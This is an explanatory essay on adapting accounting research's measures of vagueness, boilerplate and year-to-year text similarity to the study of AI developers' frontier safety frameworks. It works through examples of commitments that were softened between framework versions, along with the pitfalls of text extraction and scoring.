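# Measuring vagueness, boilerplate and repetition in corporate documents, from annual reports to frontier AI safety frameworks

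## What the measures are meant to detect

Researchers in accounting and finance have developed measures that score the wording of corporate documents. Their programs scan thousands of annual reports and measure how much of each report repeats the previous year's, how many of its phrases appear in other companies' reports, how often it gives a name or a number, and how long its sentences are. The researchers designed these measures for documents that investors read. Developers of the most capable AI models now publish a different kind of document, policies on how they will handle catastrophic risks, and they revise these policies often.

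To show that a company's policy has become vaguer from one version to the next, a reader needs a scoring rule that other people can apply with the same result. Quoting a softened sentence isn't enough, because a defender of the company can usually quote another that became firmer. The reader also needs some reason to believe that the score measures vagueness rather than something correlated with it, such as length.

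### Annual reports and safety frameworks

The 10-K is the annual report that US-listed companies must file with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). It contains the audited accounts, but much of it is prose. Since 2005 the form has included a risk-factor section, Item 1A, in which a company describes what could make its shares a bad investment. Companies have good reason to mention every conceivable risk, because having disclosed a risk helps them defend against shareholder lawsuits, but they have much less reason to explain which risks are pressing.

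A frontier safety framework is a developer's published policy on how it will identify, test for and respond to catastrophic risks from its most capable AI models. The evaluation non-profit METR introduced the idea in 2023, according to its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, and Anthropic put the first framework into effect that September. Zhu (2026), in *Silent Revision*, a study of how these documents change, gathered frameworks from twelve developers. The names vary (Responsible Scaling Policy, Preparedness Framework, Frontier Safety Framework), but the documents generally set a capability threshold, describe tests for whether a model has crossed it, and specify a consequence if it has.

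A 10-K mostly describes a company, so a vague risk factor leaves investors poorly informed. A frontier AI safety framework consists mostly of commitments by the developer, and if one is vague, nobody can show that the developer broke it.

That is now a legal question as well as a reputational one. California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect on 1 January 2026. Its framework duties apply to "large" frontier developers, which the law firm Mayer Brown (2025) describes as those with models above 10^26 computing operations and annual revenue of more than $500 million. Under the codified text, in Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*, these developers must publish a framework, comply with it and review it at least once a year. If they make a "material modification", they must publish the new version and a justification within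 30 days. They must also not mislead the public about their compliance, though the section excuses reasonable statements made in good faith. A developer that fails to follow its own framework faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, according to the California Legislature's analysis of the bill.

*Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out the European counterpart. Companies choose whether to sign the Code, and according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), they may show compliance with the EU's AI Act in other ways. Signatories must attach a changelog to each update of their framework, explaining how and why it changed, and send the update to the EU's AI Office within five business days, as Zhu summarises the duty.

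Neither regime deals with vagueness directly. Zhu points out that the California statute leaves "material modification" undefined, and that a company can justify changing its framework without listing which commitments changed. Legally requiring a company to follow its own document also gives it an incentive to word the document loosely. Outsiders therefore have to compare the old text with the new themselves, and they need to be clear about what they are looking for.

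### Five faults that are easy to confuse

Critics often call corporate prose vague, generic, repetitive, unreadable and weak all at once, but a text can have any one of these faults without the others.

A commitment is vague when informed readers cannot agree on whether a given act would keep or break it. For example, a company might promise, "We will never release a model that poses an unacceptable risk." This invented sentence is short, plain and firmly worded, but two experts with the same test results could disagree about whether a particular release had broken the promise.

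Generic wording, or boilerplate, is wording that many companies share, and it can be quite precise. For example, in its separate Frontier Compliance Framework, Anthropic commits to publishing a changelog with justifications within thirty days of a material update. Zhu found that this passage follows the California statute almost word for word. Any developer covered by the statute could use the same sentence, so it is generic even though it sets a specific deadline.

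A document may repeat itself, which researchers call redundancy, or repeat the same company's previous version, which they call stickiness. In an annual report, stickiness is a bad sign because the business has presumably changed over the year and the text has not. In a safety framework, it may mean only that the company has left a promise unchanged. Version 3.1 of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) keeps the threshold for AI that speeds up AI research unchanged from version 3.0. Whether readers should welcome that depends on how good the original sentence was, which stickiness doesn't measure.

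Text can also be hard to read but definite. Anthropic grades its safeguards in AI Safety Levels (ASLs). Under version 1.0 of its policy (Anthropic, 2023), the models that need the third level include those that become dangerous only after extra training techniques "corresponding to less than 1% of the total training cost". A newcomer will find the passage difficult, and a readability index, which is based on sentence and word length, would probably score it poorly. The 1% limit is still definite, because an engineer with access to the budget could check whether a technique falls under it.

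A commitment is weak when it requires little of the company. In its first framework, Microsoft promised to discuss every six months how the framework might need to improve. Zhu records that the 2026 version changed the interval to "at least every twelve months". Both promises are easy to check, so the new one is no vaguer than the old, but it requires the discussion only half as often. A commitment with an exact number can also be weak from the start. At the end of 2025, xAI, the developer of the Grok models, would accept a system for deployment if its dishonesty rate was below 50% on MASK, a test of whether models lie.

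Weakness and vagueness are the hardest pair to keep apart, because a single edit often produces both.

### Three test pairs

Three changes to real frameworks show how the faults combine in practice. Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, made two of them between version 2.0 (4 February 2025) and version 3.0 (22 September 2025) of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework*. Anthropic made the other when it replaced its 2023 policy with version 2.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024).

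| Pair | Earlier wording | Later wording |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold pair (Google DeepMind) | "substantially accelerating (e.g. 2x) from 2020-2024 rates" | "substantially accelerating from historical rates" |
| Safety-case pair (Google DeepMind) | "will be updated through red-teaming and revisions to our threat models" | "may be updated if deemed necessary by post-market monitoring" |
| Pause pair (Anthropic) | "commit to pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" | "act promptly to reduce interim risk to acceptable levels" |

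The threshold pair concerns the point at which AI has sped up AI research so much that Google recommends stronger protection against theft of its models. The revision removed the figure of 2x, which the "e.g." had marked as only an example, and the 2020–2024 baseline, which was fixed. Losing the baseline probably did more damage, because readers must now decide which years to use. If progress has quickened since 2024, a baseline that includes recent years sets a higher bar than the old one did.

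Zhu codes this change as a weakening, which is debatable from the words in the table alone. Without a figure, the sentence is vaguer but not clearly weaker, since a cautious company could declare the threshold crossed at 1.5x. But the revision also changed the start of the sentence. The earlier threshold covered a model that "can or has been used" to accelerate AI development, while the later one covers only a model that "has been used" to do so. Capability alone no longer triggers the threshold, which makes it weaker but no vaguer.

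In the safety-case pair, the main change is in the verb. A safety case is a reasoned argument, open to assessment, that the developer has reduced a model's severe risks to an appropriate level. Under version 2.0, Google would update it after release, drawing on red-teaming (attempts by testers to make the safeguards fail) and on new thinking about threats. Under version 3.0, it "may" do so. The new wording is weaker but hardly vague by the earlier definition, since everyone can agree that a company that never updates a safety case has not broken a promise that it may. If anything, the old sentence was more open to dispute, because it set no interval for updates. The new sentence is unclear about who does the deeming. Read literally, it assigns this to post-market monitoring, the tracking of a product after its release.

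The next sentence in version 3.0 is a new, firm commitment that material updates to a safety case "will be submitted" to a governance body for review. In version 3.1, Google dropped "if deemed necessary" but kept "may".

Anthropic's commitment to pause became both weaker and vaguer between 2023 and 2024. In 2023, the company said it would pause if its ability to scale up its models outpaced its ability to follow the safety procedures for the corresponding level. The 2024 sentence applies when a model needs the ASL-3 safeguards and the company cannot put them in place immediately. It uses the words "promptly" and "acceptable", which informed readers may interpret differently.

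Part of the commitment remained in the paragraphs under that sentence. Anthropic limited itself to interim measures that give the same level of assurance as the full standard. If no such measures were available, it would withdraw the model from use or, where the problem was security, delete its weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model. It also promised to pause the training of any model at least as capable as the one in question until the ASL-3 security standard was in place. The pause now applied to only one situation and one kind of safeguard. Someone who scores only the headline sentence will overstate this change, while someone who averages over the whole document may miss it. Zhu found no mention of the change in Anthropic's account of the revision, although the company openly explained its later decision, in version 3.0, to remove its unilateral pause commitments.

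### What happened when researchers applied every measure at once

Dyer, Lang and Stice-Lawrence (2017) applied the full set of measures together in *The evolution of 10-K textual disclosure*. They scored 75,991 annual reports (10-Ks) from 10,452 companies, covering 1996 to 2013, for length, readability, redundancy, boilerplate, stickiness, specificity and the share of numbers in the text.

Every measure changed in the way critics of corporate reporting had complained about. The median report grew from about 23,000 words to almost 50,000. Redundancy, boilerplate and stickiness rose almost continuously, while readability, specificity and the share of numbers fell.

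These trends remained when Dyer and colleagues controlled for factors such as company size, complexity and exposure to lawsuits, and when they looked at a fixed sample of firms. Those factors are, however, associated with differences between one company's report and another's. The researchers then used Latent Dirichlet Allocation, a statistical method that infers topics from words that tend to occur together and estimates how much of each document belongs to each topic. They used it to divide the text of the reports into 150 topics. Three of these accounted for virtually all of the growth in length: the fair value and impairment of assets, internal controls over financial reporting, and risk factors.

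All three topics grew because of regulation. Each expanded sharply in the years when its own new requirement was introduced (an accounting standard on fair value, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act on corporate controls, and Item 1A itself). Text on these topics also tended to be more repetitive, more generic and less specific than the rest of the report, so the report's other scores worsened as these topics took up more of it. Companies often wrote about a requirement even when it was less relevant to them, and what they wrote was particularly generic. Their text on fair value was less so, and they seem to have tailored it more.

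The same new paragraphs drove much of the change in all seven measures, so the agreement among them is weaker evidence than it seems that annual reports got worse. Dyer and colleagues call their results descriptive, take no position on whether the attributes they measured are desirable, and warn that they did not directly measure how useful the companies' disclosures were. They add that some topics may simply lend themselves to longer sentences or more standard wording.

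The same effect can occur in safety frameworks. SB 53 lists ten matters that a large developer's framework must address, from cybersecurity to internal governance. A developer that adds a section on each will shift its document's average on most of these measures, even if it leaves every older commitment unchanged. A document-wide score cannot distinguish this from a loosening of the older commitments. Telling the two apart requires matching each commitment with its successor in the next version.

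## Collecting and preparing the versions to be compared

To match each commitment with its successor, a researcher has to find every version, store each file with a digital fingerprint, extract the plain text, remove what isn't prose, split the rest into sections and sentences, and pair passages across versions. In *Textual Analysis in Accounting and Finance*, a survey of the field, Loughran and McDonald (2016) complain that most papers describe this preparation only vaguely. They recommend an appendix with the details, because small choices can change the results.

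Gun (2026), in *From Prompt to Variable*, showed how much the choice of sections and labels can change a result. He had four language-model set-ups search 10-Ks for economic shocks affecting each company, saved their answers, and then changed only the rules for using them. In the set-up where results varied most, 33.7% of 8,987 filings were counted as reporting a shock when Gun used only the risk-factor section and named events, such as the 2008 financial crisis. Adding two more sections raised the share to 45.6%. When he also counted a catch-all label for other shocks, the share rose to 89.4%, and the statistical link between shocks and financial distress changed from negative to positive.

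### Finding the versions and fixing their text

Researchers who study 10-Ks can download them from EDGAR, the SEC's public database. In *Stage One 10-X Parse Data*, the documentation for a public set of cleaned filings, McDonald warns that EDGAR is not completely stable. He once found 110 files missing from a single quarter, and he checks new downloads against older copies when he can.

Safety frameworks have no such official archive. Developers post them on their own websites and can overwrite them. Zhu therefore compiled each developer's list of versions from primary sources, starting with the framework pages and their version histories, then announcement posts, then the Internet Archive's copies of old web pages. Zhu used third-party trackers as leads to possible versions but never as the only evidence for one, and never inferred a missing version from a gap in the numbering.

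The corpus has 43 framework files from twelve developers: 31 distinct versions, nine files that developers replaced without a new version label, and three Korean-language texts from the internet company Naver. Anthropic has nine versions, xAI five and Google DeepMind four. OpenAI, Meta, Microsoft and Naver have two each. The other five developers have only one each, so their frameworks can't be compared across versions.

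That leaves nineteen pairs of consecutive versions, far fewer than the annual reports that Dyer and colleagues scored. With so few pairs, a single badly prepared file can distort the result. Loughran and McDonald point out that poorly structured filings are more common among companies of certain sizes and in certain years, so the errors don't simply average out even in a large sample.

Zhu stored each file as published, with its source and its hash, a short string of characters computed from the file's contents. Changing even a comma produces a different hash, so anyone who downloads the document later can check whether it is the same file. Zhu also checked the files against nine passages quoted with page references in *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), in which Lily Stelling and colleagues grade twelve frameworks against 65 criteria, and all nine matched.

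A hash shows that two files differ, but not whether the difference matters. Most of the nine replacements were trivial. Google, for example, corrected the spelling of a contributor's surname. But Meta's replacement for version 1.1 of its framework, which dates from March 2025, changed the substance. Meta deleted "match or" from the statement of scope, which therefore no longer covered models that only equal the most capable ones. It also changed what triggers a decision not to release a model, from "a catastrophic outcome" to "a threat scenario".

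Zhu counts both of those changes as material. A third edit in the same file replaced "i.e." with "e.g." in one of the criteria for a catastrophic outcome. Zhu codes it as immaterial, but it makes the criterion vaguer, because a complete list became a set of examples and readers must now guess what else belongs there. A comparison between "version 1.1" and Meta's 2026 framework therefore depends on which file the researcher downloaded. To address this, Zhu keeps every replaced file and gives its replacement a separate entry.

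### Extracting the text and removing what isn't prose

Developers publish many frameworks as PDFs, a format designed for display, and programs that extract their text make mistakes. In Zhu's extracted text, the earlier half of the pause pair begins "commit to pause the scaling2", because a footnote number was attached to the last word. A program that counts numbers might count that 2. In the text extracted from Microsoft's first file, "threshold" came out as "thresh". OpenAI's April 2025 file contained one claim twice, with the second copy laid over the first, so a redundancy measure would have counted a repetition that readers could not see. Someone has to check the extracted text against the original pages, which is feasible for 43 files.

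Preparing 10-Ks mainly means deleting material. McDonald calculated that the text of the report, including exhibits and tables, made up only about 7.6% of the 48 million characters in a 2012 IBM filing. His program first removes images, machine-readable data and the filing header. It then removes tables, labels the exhibits so that users can keep or drop them, and strips the remaining formatting code.

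Some companies put ordinary paragraphs inside the code for a table, so a program that deletes every table will also delete their prose. Potomac Electric Power did this throughout a 2004 filing, according to Loughran and McDonald. McDonald's program removes a table only if digits make up more than 10% of its letters and digits.

Dyer and colleagues also deleted lines with fewer than 20 characters or fewer than 15 letters and digits, which removes headings and rows of bare numbers. They dropped any paragraph that was shorter than 80 characters or in which more than half the characters were non-alphabetic.

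These rules could remove important content from a safety framework. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy contained the 54-character sentence "In the security context, we will delete model weights." If the extracted text presented it as a separate paragraph, the 80-character rule would delete one of the firmest promises in the document. A researcher comparing the cleaned texts would then not see that Anthropic removed the promise in version 3.0. McDonald's 10% test could also delete a table of numerical thresholds, which a study of vagueness needs to track.

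Cleaning frameworks by hand is safer, removing the cover, contents page, acknowledgements and changelog. Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI have all included a changelog in the framework. If it is left in, its dates and version numbers can make the document look more specific as the changelog grows.

### Splitting the text into sections and sentences

The SEC prescribes numbered sections for the 10-K, but they are still hard to find automatically because companies mislabel headings and the table of contents repeats them. To avoid matching the table of contents, Dyer and colleagues used the last complete sequence of headings in each document, but they could identify all of the sections in only 22,349 filings. Developers of AI safety frameworks choose their own headings and can rearrange them at each revision, so a researcher has to match the sections by hand.

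Sentences are even harder to handle. Loughran and McDonald (2014), in *Measuring Readability in Financial Disclosures*, found sentence length difficult to measure accurately in financial documents, and they explain why in a later survey. Programs typically remove headings, abbreviations and decimal numbers, then treat each remaining full stop as the end of a sentence. This method fails on lists and technical formatting, and the sentences it finds can be far too long unless the researcher sets a limit, such as 60 words. The survey also cites a finding by Bushee, Gow and Taylor that punctuation in numbers and abbreviations caused a routine used in an influential readability study to underestimate sentence length.

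The threshold pair shows how this could distort a comparison. In full, the earlier sentence has 20 words and the later one 16. A crude program that ends a sentence at every full stop followed by a space would split the earlier one after "e.g.", giving two sentences that average 10 words. It would leave the later one whole because it has no abbreviation. The measured average sentence length would therefore rise from 10 words to 16, even though the sentence had become shorter.

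Bulleted lists can cause larger errors. Suppose a framework contains the words "Before release, we will:" followed by five items of twelve words each, with a full stop only at the end. A program that splits text only at full stops counts one sentence of 64 words. One that also splits at line breaks counts six units averaging just under 11 words. The Fog index, a readability formula that estimates the years of schooling a reader needs, includes 0.4 times the average sentence length, so the two programs' scores for this passage would differ by about 21 years.

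Splitting the text at each line break gives a more sensible length but can separate a commitment from the words that introduce it. One item in Anthropic's version 2.2 begins "Develop plans to", without its own "we will". A program that searches for commitments by subject and verb would miss it unless the researcher added the list's opening words to each item. Bullets can also interfere with checks on a language model's output. In one of Gun's cases, four of 32 quotations ran across bullet points and failed an automatic check against the source, so the original procedure rejected the model's entire response.

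### Matching passages, including those that have moved

For each commitment in the earlier version, Zhu looks for the passage in the later version that governs the same matter. That passage may have a new number, position or wording. Zhu then reads the later version a second time to find commitments that have no predecessor.

Deciding whether a commitment has a counterpart in the next version takes judgement. OpenAI's 2023 framework promised to "continue to enable external research and government access". Zhu first recorded this promise as removed, but reclassified it as weakened after three repeat runs of the coding matched it with a discretionary clause on third-party evaluation in version 2. Incomplete texts can also skew the comparison. For Naver's 2024 framework, Zhu had to compare an English summary page with the full text of the next version, which made too many commitments look new.

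A commitment may also move to another document. Similarly, companies move material between sections of their annual reports and sometimes put management's discussion of the results in an exhibit, as Loughran and McDonald note. Researchers who study only one section, or discard the exhibits, can mistake moved text for deleted text.

Zhu therefore also collected companion documents, which developers publish alongside their frameworks. In version 2.2 of its policy, Anthropic described plans for security audits, which it expected to include a sampling-based audit of its controls and independent testing by expert red-teamers. Version 3.0 dropped the audit commitment, but Anthropic's separate Frontier Compliance Framework describes security controls as "regularly tested and independently reviewed". Zhu therefore records a relocation, although comparing only the two versions of the policy would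 suggest a removal. This is fairer but still incomplete, because the passage in the Frontier Compliance Framework doesn't mention a sampling-based audit.

Version 3.0 appeared in February 2026, but the compliance framework that Zhu could read dates from July. Anthropic had withdrawn the framework's three earlier versions from the portal that hosts it. The changelog lists them, but outsiders cannot check what the framework said about audits in February. For OpenAI's 2025 revision, Zhu disregarded a companion document because OpenAI published it thirteen months later. That seems right, since a document that did not yet exist could not have preserved the commitment at the time.

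### Scoring the whole document or only its commitments

Once the text is ready, the researcher has to decide how much of it to score. Scoring all of it is quick, requires no judgement about what counts as a promise, and allows comparison with research on annual reports. But the score also depends on how much background the framework contains, such as descriptions of risks and accounts of past work.

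Scoring only the commitments avoids that problem but requires a rule for identifying them. Zhu's rule excludes definitions and generally requires the developer to be the subject of the sentence. Read strictly, it would exclude the threshold pair, which defines a capability level and has a model as its implied subject, but Zhu includes the pair anyway. A promise to act at a threshold is vague if the threshold is vague, so a study of vagueness should also include the pair and, more generally, score each commitment together with any definition it depends on.

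An invented example shows how much the choice matters. Dyer and colleagues measure specificity as the number of names, places, amounts, percentages, dates and times per 1,000 words. Suppose a framework has 2,000 words of commitments containing 80 such details and 3,000 words of background containing 60. The table compares this framework with two revisions, each adding 3,000 words of background.

| Version | Details in commitments (2,000 words) | Details in background | Total words | Whole-document score | Commitments-only score |
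|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 80 | 60 | 5,000 | 28.0 | 40 |
| Revision A: general background added | 80 | 72 | 8,000 | 19.0 | 40 |
| Revision B: detailed history added, commitments loosened | 40 | 220 | 8,000 | 32.5 | 20 |

In revision A, the company leaves every commitment unchanged and adds a general discussion of AI risk. The whole-document score falls by about a third because the new text has few details for its length. In revision B, the company removes half the details from its commitments and adds a history of its past tests, full of dates and model names. The whole-document score rises even though the commitments are less specific. Counting details without dividing by length would not solve the problem, since the total rises in both revisions, from 140 to 152 in A and from 140 to 260 in B.

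## Comparing a document with its own previous version

The simplest way to compare two clean versions of a document is to measure how much of the old wording remains in the new one. *Lazy Prices* (Cohen, Malloy and Nguyen, 2018), a study of company filings and share prices, used four scores for this, and Dyer and colleagues used a fifth. All five are high when most of the wording is kept, but they define "the same text" differently, so an edit that lowers one score a lot can leave another unchanged.

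### Scores based on shared words

Jaccard similarity is the number of distinct words that appear in both versions, divided by the number that appear in at least one. For example, if the threshold pair includes the words "AI progress", which come directly before it in both versions of Google's framework, the earlier passage has nine words and the later one has seven. Six words appear in both (AI, progress, substantially, accelerating, from, rates) and four appear in only one ("e.g.", "2x", "2020-2024" and "historical"), so the score is 6/10, or 0.60.

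Cosine similarity also reflects how often each word occurs. The researcher counts every word in each version, multiplies the two counts for each word, adds up the products and divides by the "lengths" of the two lists of counts:

cosine = Σ(aᵢ × bᵢ) / (√Σaᵢ² × √Σbᵢ²)

Here aᵢ and bᵢ are the number of times word i occurs in the old and new versions. No word in the threshold pair occurs more than once in either version, so the cosine is 6 / (√9 × √7), or 0.76. Both scores run from 0, when the versions have no words in common, to 1.

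These figures depend partly on choices unrelated to the edit, such as how much text to compare and what counts as a word. Scoring the full sentences, of 20 and 16 words, raises the Jaccard score to 0.70 and the cosine to 0.85, because most of the extra words match. *Attentive Options Traders*, a study by Cheng, Liu and colleagues of how options markets react to annual reports, leaves numbers and single letters out of its word counts. Under that rule, "2x" and "2020-2024", the figure and baseline that Google removed, don't affect the score, and the cosine for the shorter passages rises from 0.76 to 0.86.

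Neither score depends on word order. "We will test before we release" and "We will release before we test" contain the same words, so they score a perfect 1 on both. Cheng and colleagues mention two formal criticisms of cosine, the first of which is that texts can score 1 without being identical, as these sentences do.

The second is that cosine distance, which is one minus the cosine, does not obey the triangle inequality, the rule that a direct route is never longer than a detour. Two successive revisions can each have a cosine of 0.985 with the version before, while the third version has a cosine of only 0.94 with the first. The total change is then about 0.06, twice the sum of the two steps. Anyone tracking Anthropic's nine versions should therefore compare distant versions directly as well as consecutive ones.

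### Scores based on edits

Edit distance is the smallest number of operations that turns one text into the other. Cohen and colleagues illustrate it by counting the words an editor would have to add or delete. For the threshold pair, the editor deletes "e.g.", "2x" and "2020-2024" and adds "historical", which makes four operations. Dividing four by the 16 words in the two passages combined and subtracting the result from 1 gives a similarity of 0.75.

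Their fourth score, simple similarity, uses the output of a comparison tool such as Track Changes in Microsoft Word. They count the words in all the changes and divide by the average length of the two versions, which gives 4/8, or 0.5, for the threshold pair. They then rescale the result against the most heavily changed document in the sample. With only nineteen pairs of framework versions, one drastic rewrite could raise every other pair's score, so it is better to report the ratio without rescaling.

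Edit distance does take word order into account, but it exaggerates the effect of moving text. If a company moves an unaltered paragraph from page 2 to page 9, most of the paragraph counts as deleted and written again. Aikawa and Yoshida (2026) avoid this in *Assessing Post-Reform Changes in Risk Disclosure Quality*, a study of Japanese annual reports, by matching sentences first. They split both versions into sentences and pair them one-to-one with the Hungarian algorithm, a standard matching method, so that the total number of character edits is as small as possible. Every character in an unpaired sentence counts as an edit. They then divide the total by the combined number of characters in both versions and subtract the result from 1. The threshold pair scores 0.84 on this measure.

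This is probably the best of the automatic scores for a safety framework, because developers rearrange their documents so freely, but it has weaknesses. If a company splits one commitment into two sentences, only one can be paired with the original, and the other counts as new. Moving a sentence doesn't change the score, even if it moves from a list headed "we will" to a list headed "we may consider". The algorithm also pairs sentences by comparing their letters, whereas Zhu paired commitments by what they govern.

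### Repeated eight-word phrases

Dyer and colleagues call a sentence sticky if it contains an eight-word phrase that also appears in the company's previous annual report, and they count all the words in sticky sentences. In the median report, 67% of the words were in such sentences. The number of these words roughly tripled between 1996 and 2013, while the length of the median report about doubled.

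The phrase can come from anywhere in the previous report, so text that has only moved still counts as repeated. The measure is also very tolerant of small edits, because one matching phrase makes the whole sentence count. Replacing one word in a sentence of sixteen or more words always leaves an unbroken run of at least eight. In the threshold pair, the full sentence from the later version shares a run of thirteen words with the earlier one, so all sixteen of its words count as sticky, including "historical".

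In a short sentence, by contrast, changing one word can alter every eight-word phrase. Anthropic's "In the security context, we will delete model weights" has nine words and so only two eight-word phrases, both of which contain "will". Changing "will" to "may" would take the sentence from fully sticky to not sticky at all.

The measure also does not count deletions. If a company removes half of its commitments and leaves the rest unchanged, every remaining sentence is sticky and the new version scores 100%. A researcher can detect the deletions by reversing the calculation, to find the percentage of the old version's words that are in sentences with a phrase in common with the new version.

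### Changing "will" to "may"

Suppose a framework contains this sentence of twenty different words: "The company will delay release of any new model until outside experts confirm that its safeguards meet every published standard." In the next version, the company changes "will" to "may". It no longer has to wait for the experts and can release the model at any time.

Nineteen of the twenty words are the same, so the cosine is 19/20, or 0.95. The other scores are all 0.90 or higher, and each is at least as high as the threshold pair's.

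| Score | Threshold pair | "Will" changed to "may" |
|---|---|---|
| Jaccard | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| Cosine | 0.76 | 0.95 |
| Edit distance, by word | 0.75 | 0.95 |
| Edit distance, by character | 0.84 | 0.98 |
| Words in sticky sentences (full sentence) | 100% | 100% |

Replacing "delay" with "postpone" would also give a cosine of 0.95, although the meaning would stay the same. Changing "may" back to "will" would restore the commitment, and the cosine would again be 0.95.

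The effect almost disappears in a whole document. In a framework of about 5,000 words, "the" might occur 300 times, "and" and "of" 200 times each, "to" 150 times, "will" 60 times and "may" 20 times. If the squared counts of all the other words add up to 40,000 and the company changes half of the "wills" to "mays", the cosine between the two versions is 0.996. The median annual report in Cheng and colleagues' sample scored 0.988 against its predecessor, so the framework would appear to have changed less than a typical annual report, even though it had lost half of its firm promises.

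Researchers often reduce the influence of common words such as "the", but the usual methods would make this problem worse. S&P Global's *Textual Consistency in Corporate Filings Signals Outperformance* (2021) uses a version of cosine similarity that gives more weight to words that few documents contain. In the standard form of this weighting, any word that appears in every document has a weight of zero, which would probably include "will" and "may". Other researchers delete common words. Before fitting their topic model, Dyer and colleagues removed a list of the most frequent words in annual reports, including "will", "may" and "shall". That was reasonable for finding topics, but a study of commitments would need to keep those words.

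### Correcting for length

Long documents tend to have higher cosine scores than short ones, even when nobody has copied anything, because the frequencies of common words get closer to their usual values as a text gets longer. The problem also occurs outside finance. Higgins (2016) patented a correction for similarity scores of this kind in *System and Method for Handling the Confounding Effect of Document Length*, and the patent's index terms link it to automated essay marking.

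Brown and Tucker (2011), in *Large-Sample Evidence on Firms' Year-over-Year MD&A Modifications*, introduced the cosine method to accounting research and corrected it for document length. They studied the section of the 10-K in which managers discuss the company's results. Their raw score is one minus the cosine, so a higher number means more change. They estimated how this score varies with length across all the filings, then subtracted from each section's raw score the score expected for its length. For example, if sections of 8,000 words typically have a raw score of 0.12 and one company's section scores 0.20, its corrected score is 0.08. A negative corrected score means the section changed less than expected for its length.

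The correction needs a large sample, and nineteen pairs of framework versions from seven developers are too few to estimate the relationship with any confidence. It also doesn't account for added text, which can lower both similarity and specificity scores even if every old commitment stays the same. For example, if a framework uses 1,000 different words and the only change in the next version is a new section that introduces 400 more, the Jaccard score is 1,000/1,400, or 0.71. Scoring matched commitments one at a time avoids both problems.

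Brown and Tucker also provide some of the best evidence that the score reflects real changes at a company. Companies that had gone through larger economic changes rewrote this section more. Over the decade they studied, the average amount of rewriting fell, even as the sections grew longer, and share prices reacted less to rewriting. Brown and Tucker suggest that the section had become less useful to investors.

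### What changes in annual reports predicted

Cohen and colleagues reached a different conclusion about usefulness. They collected the annual and quarterly reports that US companies filed from 1995 to 2014 and compared each one with the report for the same period a year earlier. Every month they sorted companies into five groups by similarity. They calculated the return from buying shares in the group that had changed its reports least and betting against the group that had changed them most, holding each position for three months.

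The strategy earned between 0.34% and 0.58% a month, or up to about 7% a year, after adjusting for standard risk factors and giving larger companies more weight. The pattern held for all four similarity scores. Share prices barely moved when the reports came out, but the shares of companies that had rewritten their reports did worse over the following months. These companies also had lower earnings later and went bankrupt more often. Cohen and colleagues infer that investors had not compared the two years' reports. In support, they found that the delayed effect was weaker where more people had downloaded both.

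The study's most quoted figure, 188 basis points a month (over 22% a year) for changes to the risk-factor section alone, is the upper end of a range. The results for individual sections varied with the specification, and the researchers call them "suggestive but not definitive". In an early draft, Cohen and colleagues put the risk-factor effect from 2003 onwards at over 100 basis points a month, which is still large.

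The four scores agree less well than the common pattern suggests. The correlation between cosine and simple similarity was only 0.19, though it was above 0.5 for every other pair. The average report scored 0.87 on cosine and 0.15 on simple similarity. Calling a document "87% similar" to its predecessor therefore means little without naming the score.

The researchers could not tell from the scores whether a change was good or bad news, so they counted negative words in the changed text and classed 86% of the changes as negative. One likely reason is that shareholders sue companies for leaving out bad news much more often than for leaving out good news. The few positive changes predicted higher returns. Change was a warning sign on average because most changes were negative. Nobody has shown that this holds for safety frameworks, and a study of those frameworks would be trying to find out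 whether revisions mostly loosen commitments.

### Whether the effect has lasted

Malloy told Harvard Magazine (2019) that he expected returns to become less predictable once investors used the same computing tools to compare reports. Later studies have found mixed results.

Using data from 1996 to 2017, Cheng and colleagues found that the effect came mainly from companies whose shares have tradable options and was not significant among the others. They also found that options traders reacted within weeks of a report, paying more for protection against a fall in the share price. This reaction was significant only when the changed text had an above-median share of negative words. So at least some investors read the changes promptly, and share prices may respond slowly as much because of barriers between the options and stock markets as because of laziness.

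The most recent test found no weakening in the link between changes in filings and stock returns. *Reading Between the Lines* (Nguyen and Shim, 2026) applied the Jaccard score to the 1,000 largest US stocks from April 1995 to September 2025. The third of companies that changed their filings most trailed the market by about 1.5% a year, and the third that changed least beat it by 1.4%. The gap was wider, at about four percentage points, from 2015 to 2025, a period after the original study's data end. Nguyen and Shim work for Research Affiliates, an investment firm with a commercial interest in such signals. They concede that the decade may have favoured large, established companies with stable reports.

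Nguyen and Shim's main example shows that a single score can reflect different kinds of change. Citigroup's similarity to its previous annual report fell from 0.72 to 0.50 in the report it filed in February 2008, months before its government rescues. The score fell both because the bank had added warnings and a section on its exposure to real estate and because it had merged several business segments in its discussion of results. Nguyen and Shim add that the reports of Enron and Silicon Valley Bank contained little warning before those companies collapsed.

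### Using the scores on safety frameworks

With so few framework versions to compare, similarity scores are most useful for finding passages that someone should read. A researcher can calculate the edit distance for each matched pair of commitments and read every pair that isn't identical. Setting a cut-off, such as ignoring pairs with a similarity above 0.9, would save time but would miss the change from "will" to "may".

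Reading is also necessary because a word that seems to weaken a statement may be part of a fuller disclosure. Cohen and colleagues' early draft describes how the data-storage company NetApp changed "We are a party to lawsuits" to "We may be a party to lawsuits and other claims" in 2011. The word "may" is weaker on its own, but the new sentence also mentioned government investigations for the first time, about six months before news reports alleged that the Syrian government was using NetApp's equipment for surveillance.

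A passage that hasn't changed is harder to interpret. It may have been precise enough from the start that nobody needed to clarify it, or so vague that it fits whatever the company does. Anyone who compares the two versions of Microsoft's framework can see that the company switched from six-monthly to yearly discussions of it. If Microsoft had originally promised to hold them "regularly", it could have made the same change in practice without altering the text.

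## Measuring wording shared across companies

Similarity scores show how much wording a company has kept from its earlier documents, but not whether that wording was ever specific to that company. Researchers therefore measure boilerplate by comparing a company's document with those of other companies.

### Counting shared phrases

Dyer and colleagues listed every four-word phrase in the annual reports for a given year and kept the phrases that at least 75% of companies used. A report's boilerplate score is the share of its words that appear in sentences containing one of these phrases. The median report scored about 29%. The number of words in such sentences roughly tripled between 1996 and 2013.

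Japanese researchers Aikawa and Yoshida use a longer phrase and a lower threshold, counting eight-word phrases that appear in at least 30% of companies' risk disclosures. They suggest the rules differ because software for Japanese splits text into units smaller than English words.

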